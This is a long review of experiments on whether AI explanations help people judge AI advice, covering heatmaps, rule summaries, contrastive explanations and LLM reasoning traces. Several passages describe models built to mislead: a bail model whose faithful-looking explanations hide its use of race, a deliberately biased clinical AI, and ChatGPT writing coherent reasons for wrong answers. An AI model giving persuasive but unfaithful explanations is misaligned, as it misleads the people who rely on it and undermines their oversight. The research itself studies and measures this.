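Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so the students could see how often the classifier was right. They then predicted whether it would get each of 50 new, unlabeled photos right. Students who had seen boxes around the background expected significantly more mistakes than either of the other groups. They also gave a significantly lower estimate of the classifier's percentage accuracy than students who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes did not significantly raise the estimates.

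Nourani and colleagues call this an underestimate, because the boxes had no effect on how often the labels were right. But it may be reasonable to expect a classifier that looks at the grass to fail on new photos, just as the wolf classifier would have failed on a husky in the snow. No real classifier existed, so nobody can test how accurate it would have been on new photos. The students also had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether their lower opinion would have affected their decisions.

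Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, came closer to testing a decision. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to predict whether the defendant would flee or reoffend. Most students wanted to leave out race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the other two facts.

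They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a set of if-then rules that matched the model's prediction for at least 97% of defendants. Then 41 of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
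| The model's own rules | included | left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | included | included | 10% |
| Explanation | left out | left out | 70% |
| Explanation | left out | included | 88% |

Each row represents only about ten students, so 9.1% and 10% are probably one student each. The gap between these rows and the others is still hard to attribute to chance. Most of the reasons students gave for their answers were about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

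An explanation can leave out race and still match the model's predictions because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this for an extreme case. Suppose two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, always have the same value, and the model predicts "risky" whenever *x*₂ ≥ 0. An explanation that predicts "risky" whenever *x*₁ ≥ 0 will always agree with the model, although the model never uses *x*₁. Researchers who measure faithfulness by how often the predictions match would give this explanation a perfect score.

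The students had read a warning that the rules showed only correlations, but most of those whose explanation left out race and gender trusted the model anyway. Another six students could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, and only one trusted the model.

### Decisions about single cases

The law students judged a whole model without seeing any of its predictions. People who use an AI at work usually see its answer to a particular case and can compare it with their own.

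Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, had people sort 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then sort them again with help from one of three classifiers. The classifiers were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The researchers made the worst one by training a good classifier on reversed labels. Each person's classifier highlighted the four words that mattered most to its prediction, four random words, or nothing. After exclusions, 286 people remained, about 32 for each of the nine combinations of accuracy and highlighting.

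The decisive words were a faithful explanation. When the researchers kept only those words, the classifiers' output stayed the same for at least 97% of tweets, compared with 72% to 77% for four random words. The decisive words probably also made more sense to readers, so the experiment varied faithfulness and coherence together.

The table shows people's average trust scores from a questionnaire and how often they changed an answer to match the classifier's. The percentages are out of the cases where such a change was possible.

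| Classifier | Highlighted words | Trust | Changed right to wrong | Changed wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | decisive | 2.7 | 36% | 32% |
| | random | 2.7 | 17% | 19% |
| | none | 3.0 | 6% | 26% |
| 76% accurate | decisive | 2.6 | 12% | 27% |
| | random | 2.2 | 13% | 19% |
| | none | 2.6 | 11% | 33% |
| 3% accurate | decisive | 1.9 | 7% | 17% |
| | random | 2.0 | 7% | 25% |
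| | none | 2.0 | 9% | 33% |

Accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did. Highlighting random words significantly reduced trust in the classifier with 76% accuracy, while highlighting decisive words did not. Both kinds of highlighting reduced trust in the 97% classifier, and neither changed trust in the 3% classifier, which people already distrusted.

People's behaviour often differed from what they reported. People who saw decisive words from the 97% classifier reported trusting it less than people who saw no highlighting, yet they followed its mistakes six times as often (36% against 6%). This is not strong evidence that sensible explanations cause overreliance, because the classifier made only about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each percentage comes from about 30 decisions. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per person, and there the rates were almost equal. Papenmeier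 and colleagues describe the behavioural results as ambiguous.

A larger experiment varied the quality of the explanations but not of the AI. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, recruited 1,058 people online to guess the ages of people in photos, usually with a prediction from an AI. All the predictions came from the same model, but there were three kinds of heatmap. Sensible heatmaps came from that model and mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face. Spurious heatmaps came from another model, which the researchers had trained on photos where the brightness of the background depended on the person's age. These often highlighted the background as well as the face. Random heatmaps were blobs near the edge of the photo and didn't come from any model.

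| | Average error in years | Change in distance from the AI's prediction | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | | |
| Prediction only | 8.4 | | |
| Sensible heatmap | 8.0 | −0.4 | 5.37 |
| Spurious heatmap | 8.5 | +0.5 | 5.05 |
| Random heatmap | 8.7 | +0.5 | 4.71 |

The middle column shows how much closer to the AI's prediction (or further from it) people's guesses were than when they saw only the prediction. Neither the errors nor these distances differed significantly between the three kinds of heatmap. Introducing the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot, led to the same average error in people's guesses as showing the sensible heatmaps, 8.0 years.

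The ratings are surprisingly high for blobs on a wall. This may be partly because the question asked both how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Someone could give a blob a high rating just because it was easy to understand.

Ignoring the odd heatmaps was also a sound choice in this experiment, because the predictions shown with them were as good as those other participants saw, and using the predictions reduced people's errors. The random heatmaps were equally odd for good and bad predictions, so nobody could have used them to identify the bad ones. The experiment could therefore test whether nonsensical explanations put people off useful advice, but not whether they can warn people about harmful advice.

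### Clinicians and a biased AI

In an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023, the odd heatmaps were a sign of a real problem with the AI. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI for some patients, and for others from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to give a high risk of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older.

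Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. When the AI was biased, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bones whose low density is a sign of old age. The clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate without any AI. The table shows changes from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
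| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps made up for about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that the clinicians lost to the biased AI, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Even at the favourable end, clinicians with heatmaps would have been about four points less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. One would expect this if they were accepting the AI's exaggerated risk estimates.

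To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the red area covers bone, remember that bone is not evidence of pneumonia, and work out that the AI may be using it to estimate age. Even then, the patient could have pneumonia. Many clinicians may not have been looking for such a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% did not know AI could be systematically biased.

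### Explanations that point to evidence

Nonsensical explanations can greatly affect decisions in some tasks. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, asked 160 people online 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether someone had cut an orange on a plate. One group answered alone, and the others also saw an AI's answers, which were right for 16 of the 20 questions. Some saw explanations that marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions and objects the AI had detected there. Others saw explanations taken from different questions.

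People with the matching explanations made significantly fewer errors than people who saw only the AI's answers. People with the mismatched explanations made significantly more errors, did worse even than people without an AI, and agreed with the AI less often. The groups with an AI did not differ significantly in their estimates of its accuracy, probably because everyone saw the correct answer after each question.

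The paper concludes that people with mismatched explanations came to distrust the AI and rejected its correct answers. The explanations may instead have misled them about the video. Someone who jumps to the marked segment and sees no orange may decide that nobody cut one, whatever they think of the AI. The experiment can't distinguish between these two causes, but in either case the explanation affected which evidence people looked at. A heatmap on a face affects this much less, because the whole face is in view.

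A plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that people will follow the AI either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs from the Eurovision Song Contest were winners or losers. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful to the AI. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none, and participants tended to go with their own intuition.

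### How people combine explanations with what they know

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI. Half judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone had already judged the same cases without the AI. The AI then gave its prediction with either LIME scores or two similar past cases, each shown with the AI's prediction and the right answer.

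The researchers identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the AI:

- Intuition about the outcome. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored a prediction that said otherwise.
- Intuition about features. Participants rejected a prediction when they disagreed with how much weight the AI had given to age or education, for example.
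- Intuition about the limits of AI. Participants doubted predictions about unusual cases, or predictions in which gender had a high weight.

People check whether an explanation is coherent only when they use their intuition about features. Someone who is sure of the outcome may never look at the explanation, in which case its coherence can't affect their decision.

With LIME scores, participants who had been right when judging alone saw a wrong answer from the AI in 31 cases and switched to it in 18. In eight of the 18, they said they were unsure of their own judgement, and in six they agreed with the explanation. In the other four, they followed the AI even though they disagreed with the explanation, for example because the highlighted words seemed meaningless. In six other cases, participants abandoned a correct answer that the AI shared, mostly because they objected to a detail of the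 explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature.

People can also find a way to make sense of an odd explanation. One participant saw the AI predict "professor" and highlight medical words, decided the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. Researchers who design an explanation to be nonsensical can't be sure participants will find it nonsensical.

The similar cases made it clearer that the AI might be wrong. If the AI had been wrong about both cases, most participants were eager to overrule it. When the AI was wrong in the biography task, participants who had answered correctly on their own kept their answer 75% of the time with similar cases and 41% of the time with LIME scores. In the income task the difference was small (50% and 43%). Chen and colleagues treat these figures as exploratory, because they had few participants and did not set out to test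 hypotheses.

### Why decisions change less reliably than opinions

Apart from the video experiment, these studies suggest that coherence affects people's opinions more reliably than their decisions. There are several possible reasons.

Inattention may explain some of the results, but not all of them. In the age experiment, people with sensible heatmaps spent only about six seconds on each photo, but some of those with random heatmaps clearly noticed the problem. One wrote that the AI "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed it because the ages sounded mostly correct. The participants who thought aloud also criticised explanations and then followed the AI.

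The experiments may also have been too small to detect real effects. Chu and colleagues calculated a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference in average error, but they based this on older data, in which guesses seem to have varied less than in their own experiment. They measured a difference of 0.7 years between random and sensible heatmaps, and their published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to about 1.4 years. The AI's predictions themselves reduced the error by only 1.6 years, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that would matter in practice. People's errors, their agreement with the AI and their ratings also all followed the order one would expect if coherence had a small effect.

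The trial with the biased AI is more conclusive. Full protection would have produced a gain of 11.3 points, but the confidence interval excludes any gain above 7.2.

A lack of domain knowledge is a less convincing reason. People don't need training to know that a wall doesn't show a person's age, and clinicians know that pneumonia is not a bone disease. Knowledge does seem to help people judge the AI's answer directly. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin diseases. Non-experts trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, while incorrect assistance did not mislead the primary care clinicians. The experiment also included heatmaps and similar images, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. The primary care clinicians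 may have found the AI's answers easier to check than the clinicians with the biased AI did, since acute respiratory failure is hard to diagnose even from a full set of test results.

Heatmaps themselves may explain too little. A heatmap shows where the model looked but not what it concluded from that area. Highlighted wrinkles could count towards an age of 50 or 70, and a clinician can't tell from highlighted bone that the AI has used the patient's age. Even experts seem to gain little from heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, reports that AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons from 82.5% to 87.7%, and that adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. Explanations had clearer effects when people could see the problem directly, as with a rule that mentioned race, or check the evidence,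 as with a marked segment of video. But these experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so format may not be the only cause.

Finally, a shift in opinion changes a yes-or-no decision only if it makes the other choice look better. In the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, an odd explanation lowered a doctor's trust in the output, but accepting the output could still be the better choice. This applies less to guessing ages, where a little distrust can move a guess by a year. The law students' decisions fit this account well, because most of the students seem to have regarded the use of race or gender as reason enough to reject a model.

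## Experiments that compare decisions with and without explanations

A hospital that already uses the pneumonia software will want to know whether its doctors decide better with the heatmaps than with the risk estimates alone. To find out, researchers give two groups the same cases and AI advice, but show explanations to only one group. They compare the groups' accuracy, how often each group follows wrong advice (overreliance) and how often it rejects correct advice (underreliance).

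Suppose a doctor decides whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, with advice from software that is right about 75 of them. There are two possible answers, so the doctor is correct only when following right advice or rejecting wrong advice. The table shows how the doctor might do without explanations and with three invented kinds of explanation.

| | No explanation | Kind A | Kind B | Kind C |
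|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice (of 75) | 60 | 63 | 66 | 60 |
| Accepts wrong advice (of 25) | 10 | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Agrees with the software | 70 | 76 | 78 | 66 |
| Decides correctly | 75 | 75 | 79 | 79 |

With explanations of kind A, the doctor agrees with the software more often but is no more accurate, because three extra mistakes cancel out three extra correct decisions. Kind B makes the doctor eight percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong. Accuracy rises only because the software is right more often than it is wrong. Kind C raises accuracy to the same level as kind B, but it does so because the doctor catches four more of the software's mistakes.

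An experiment that reports only accuracy can't distinguish kind B from kind C. The difference would matter if the software got worse. If it were right about only 50 patients and the doctor accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the doctor would make 70 correct decisions without explanations, 70 with kind B and 78 with kind C.

### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as covering 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and one experiment can produce several if it has several groups or measures.

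Each effect size is Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. This puts different tasks on a common scale, where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The table compares people working with an AI to people working alone, and also to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| | Effect sizes | Compared with people alone | Compared with the better of the two |
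|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations | 142 | 0.62 | −0.25 |
| AI without explanations | 228 | 0.65 | −0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did considerably better with an AI's help than alone, but that on average the two together did worse than the better of them alone. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

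Two limitations weaken the null result on explanations. Many of the experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and any of these differences could have hidden an effect. The analysis also recorded only whether people saw an explanation, so it counted useful and useless explanations the same. However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis that likewise found no benefit from explanations over predictions alone.

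The relative ability of the people and the AI mattered much more than explanations did. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with several tasks, in which some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. When classifying bird photos, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

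The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers that AI agents found and read. This time, people's gains over working alone were significantly larger when the AI gave explanations (*p* = .002). But this result is exploratory. It comes from one of many comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways. Explanations would also produce larger gains over people alone if they simply made people agree more often with an AI that performed better than they did.

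### Fake reviews and real opinions

Experiments that compare the same advice with and without explanations avoid most of these problems. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran one with three sets of questions and an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Two of the sets asked whether a review of a book or a beer was positive, and the third tested reading comprehension. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase this improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

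Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which most people find hard. Guo and colleagues later used their framework for valuing explanations to reanalyse the data from both papers. The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed people's accuracy, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

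| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Influential words highlighted | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| | Two similar reviews | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| | Random words highlighted | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.02 overall |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | −0.03 to 0.01 overall |

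The four kinds in the last two rows included highlights chosen by human experts, which did no better than the AI's own.

According to Guo and colleagues, the tasks differ in how much people could still improve. Without explanations, people's decisions about the hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the information an ideal reader could have used. The highlighted words and similar reviews contained some of the missing information. People can usually tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, so explanations of those predictions could add little. Guo and colleagues point out that their calculation would have predicted this before the experiment.

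Their account doesn't explain why random highlights, which contained no information about the review or the AI, still raised accuracy by seven points. Real highlights raised it by only three points more, and the confidence intervals overlap. Any highlighting probably made the AI look more credible, so people followed it more often, as with kind B in the invented example. That helps if the AI is much better than the people using it. Bansal and colleagues note that earlier studies found that explanations helped only when the AI alone did better than both the people and the best team. In their own experiment, the AI and the people were about equally good, and following the AI more often brought no overall gain.

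### Agreement that looks like evidence

Mishra and colleagues measured this pattern directly by asking 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photos, the specifications and an overall verdict from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photos alone and the specifications alone. Half of each group also saw written explanations for the verdicts they were shown.

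| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People who saw the richest display were 9.6 percentage points more likely to follow correct advice than people who saw the plainest, and 8.4 points more likely to follow wrong advice. They decided correctly more often because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been right half the time and people had followed and overridden it at the rates observed, they would have decided correctly 55.8% of the time with the plainest display and 56.4% with the richest. Even the best group did worse than the AI alone, which was right about 75% of the cars.

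Written explanations had a somewhat better effect than separate verdicts. They significantly raised accuracy, by about three points on average. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often with written explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), but this difference could be due to chance. Separate verdicts significantly lowered the rate at which people overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8%. The experiment did not show that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because the increase in agreement did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

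The separate verdicts affected people's decisions only when the verdicts agreed. People who saw that the photos and specifications led to the same verdict followed correct advice 80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% for people who saw only the overall verdict. They also overrode wrong advice less often, 25.0% of the time instead of 37.5%. This internal coherence made people more likely to follow the AI's advice even though it was not a sign of accuracy. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake.

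Showing the separate verdicts changed almost nothing when they conflicted. Participants got no explanation of what a conflict meant and no feedback on whether their decisions were right, so they couldn't learn from experience which signs to trust. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) calls for experiments that build in and test this kind of learning, so that people can adapt how they work with an AI.

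### Explanations that make mistakes easy to find

The written explanations described how the AI had judged a car but gave buyers no new evidence about it, so buyers couldn't use them to verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld consider such verification essential. For example, anyone can check an AI's proposed route out of a maze if it is drawn on the maze, but not from a list of the features that most influenced the AI, because the list could be accurate even if the route were blocked.

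Guo and colleagues object that explanations can also help indirectly, as the odd heatmaps did in the Bayes' rule illustration. Even a general statement of an AI's accuracy can improve decisions if it leads people to better use what only they know.

The objection is right in principle, but an indirect clue helps people only if they notice it and know what it means. The clinicians who worked with a biased AI had such a clue, heatmaps that highlighted bone, and gained little from it.

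Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people compare the effort of checking the AI's answer with what they stand to gain, and follow the AI without checking if the effort isn't worth it.

Suppose someone earns £1 for finding the right exit from a maze, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Following the AI earns 80p on average. Solving the maze alone earns the full £1 but takes effort that the person would pay 50p to avoid, so it is worth only 50p to them. They will follow the AI. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 10p makes checking worth 90p, so they will check. Other changes have different effects:

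- If the explanation takes 45p of effort to understand, checking is worth only 55p, and they will still follow the AI.
- If the maze is so easy that solving it takes 10p of effort, they will solve it with or without an explanation.
- If the prize is £3, checking is worthwhile even with the difficult explanation, because it is worth £2.55 and following the AI is worth £2.40.

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, they followed it less often when they had explanations, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced this overreliance. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the explanations were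 easier to follow or the mazes were harder.

This may explain some of the earlier null results. In tasks like the reading comprehension questions used by Bansal and colleagues, checking an explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question, so the explanation gives people little reason to check an answer they would otherwise have accepted.

Making people think harder is another way to reduce overreliance. In an earlier experiment described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, researchers tried this with measures such as delaying the explanation. People followed wrong advice less often, but also correct advice. An explanation that makes advice easier to check could avoid this trade-off, because people who check can accept right answers as well as reject wrong ones.

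Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a route by tracing it. A doctor who looks at the patch of lung that a heatmap highlights may still not know whether the patient has pneumonia. In the most encouraging study of real work, Senoner and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps improved the performance of factory workers inspecting products and of radiologists, compared with the AI's predictions alone. Heatmaps suit inspection because a defect is often easy to recognise once someone knows where to look. They didn't significantly help the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours, perhaps because finding a tumour doesn't reveal its grade.

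### Explanations that address a likely mistake

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how well explanations teach. The researchers asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists the reasons for choosing pilates. A contrastive explanation starts from resistance training, which many people would choose, and explains that it builds muscle but does less for flexibility.

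To generate the contrastive explanations, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on lay people's. A program compared the two models' choices on intensity, goals and preferences, and a language model turned the differences into a short text. The method uses people's prior beliefs to predict what they will get wrong and explain why, whereas the coherence criterion favours explanations that fit those beliefs.

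Participants made five choices alone, 14 with help, and another five alone. The simulated AI was right in 10 of the 14. The table shows the share of correct choices (adjusted for how well people did at the start) and how often people followed wrong advice.

| | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 31% | | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
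| Contrastive explanation | 56% | 58% | 47% |

People who had seen contrastive explanations later did significantly better without the AI than people who had seen one-sided ones. While they had the AI's help, the two groups were about equally accurate and followed wrong advice just as often. On questions the AI got wrong, people who had its help chose correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

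The design of the contrastive explanations may have contributed to this overreliance. When the AI recommended a poor exercise, the explanation compared it with another wrong one that people were less likely to choose. The comparison could make the AI's choice look good without mentioning the right answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing what happens when the alternative is better than the AI's choice, and showing contrastive explanations mainly when the AI is confident.

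The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable than the comparison with people who had no AI. The researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with an AI, which probably made those groups look better. No group saw the AI's recommendations without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much people would have learned from the recommendations alone. The final test came immediately after the practice, and nobody has tested whether the improvement lasts.

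## When a language model writes the explanation

The heatmaps and word scores in earlier experiments mostly came from programs that measured how a model responded to its input. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes a paragraph of reasons for its answer, usually without being asked. The reasons support the answer, but they may have little to do with how the model arrived at it.

A language model can also write such a paragraph for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, in a separate chat, why the wrong answer was correct. It gave reasons both times, and nine of the 12 paragraphs supporting a wrong answer contained no contradictions.

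As in the earlier illustration with Bayes' rule, a sensible explanation gives people no more reason to trust an answer if wrong answers get sensible explanations as often as right ones do. Experiments can show how close language models come to this case. They need to measure the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, because an explanation that only makes people more likely to accept any answer leaves that gap about the same.

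### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

Language models produce at least three kinds of text that people treat as explanations. A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before they answer. A summary is a shorter version of the trace, often written by another model. An explanation written afterwards gives reasons for a finished answer, and can come from a different model than the one that answered.

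Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia. The trace might show that it considered heart failure at length and nearly chose it. A summary could leave this out, and there would be no reason to include it in an explanation written afterwards.

Of the three, the trace is closest to the model's actual process, but it is not a reliable record of that process. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) cite research in which models did not always follow their traces, and traces that made no sense still led to correct answers. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries instead of full traces.

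Many users don't make these distinctions. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked how they understood its replies. Nine thought the reasons ChatGPT gave at least partly explained how it had reached its answer, especially when the reply went step by step or cited sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected this idea. A fourth participant also rejected it, saying that ChatGPT describes how a normal person would reach the answer.

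### An experiment with five displays

Palod and colleagues studied what people do when they can't check an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

Each person saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment. The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups:

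- One group saw only the answer.
- Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace.
- Another saw a summary of the trace, which GPT-4o-mini had written.
- Another saw reasons in favour of the answer, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards.
- The last group saw arguments both for and against the answer, also written afterwards by DeepSeek V3.

| What people saw | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, right answers | Accepted, wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy |
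|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The accuracy figures are as published, and the one for summaries is about a point lower than the acceptance rates imply.

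According to the abstract, traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, and only arguments both for and against an answer made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Traces and one-sided explanations also significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, according to the introduction.

The table does not support this. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanation, and lower with every kind of explanation. In a footnote, Palod and colleagues suggest that people in the no-explanation group knew too little to judge a bare answer. That is plausible, since someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust rate of 50%.

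People who saw only the answer accepted right answers 6 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21 points for people who also saw either the trace or arguments for and against the answer. Compared with people who saw only the answer, those with traces accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones. Those with arguments on both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their overall acceptance rate was the same. Only the one-sided reasons raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

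The experiment is too small to rank the four kinds of explanation or to show that any of them widened the gap. Each group made only about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if every judgment were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase in the gap from 6 to 21 points would run from about −5 to 34 points. Judgments by the same person are probably related, which would widen the interval.

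Participants also said beforehand whether they knew how to solve each problem. On problems they could not solve, they were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. When they knew the answer, they were right 80.0% of the time with the answer alone but only 61.5% with arguments for and against. Some people may have abandoned a sound judgment because of the counterarguments, but these subgroups are even smaller.

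### Helpful-looking reasons

Participants in the same experiment rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided reasons, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided reasons scored highest even though DeepSeek V3 wrote them and a different model had produced the answers.

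These ratings went with large differences in acceptance. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. For summaries, the rates were 77.3% and 25.0%. The published figures also make it possible to work out how often the answers were wrong in each case:

| | Rated helpful: accepted | Rated helpful: actually wrong | Rated unhelpful: accepted | Rated unhelpful: actually wrong |
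|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 87% | 45% | 36% | 56% |
| Summary of the trace | 77% | 48% | 25% | 53% |

Answers with unhelpful summaries were barely more likely to be wrong, yet people accepted them a third as often as answers with helpful summaries. Ratings of traces were a slightly better guide to whether an answer was right. People rated the explanation after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Still, people's impressions of an explanation were much more closely related to whether they accepted the answer than to whether it was correct.

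### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues ran a larger experiment with clearer results. They asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions each and showed them replies from a fictional language model, Theta, that was right half the time. Each reply gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants then answered the question themselves and rated the reply on 1-to-7 scales, including one for actionability.

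| Reply | Agreed, right answers | Agreed, wrong answers | Actionability, right answers | Actionability, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.56 | 2.91 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.14 | 5.32 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.90 | 4.59 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 6.13 | 5.62 |

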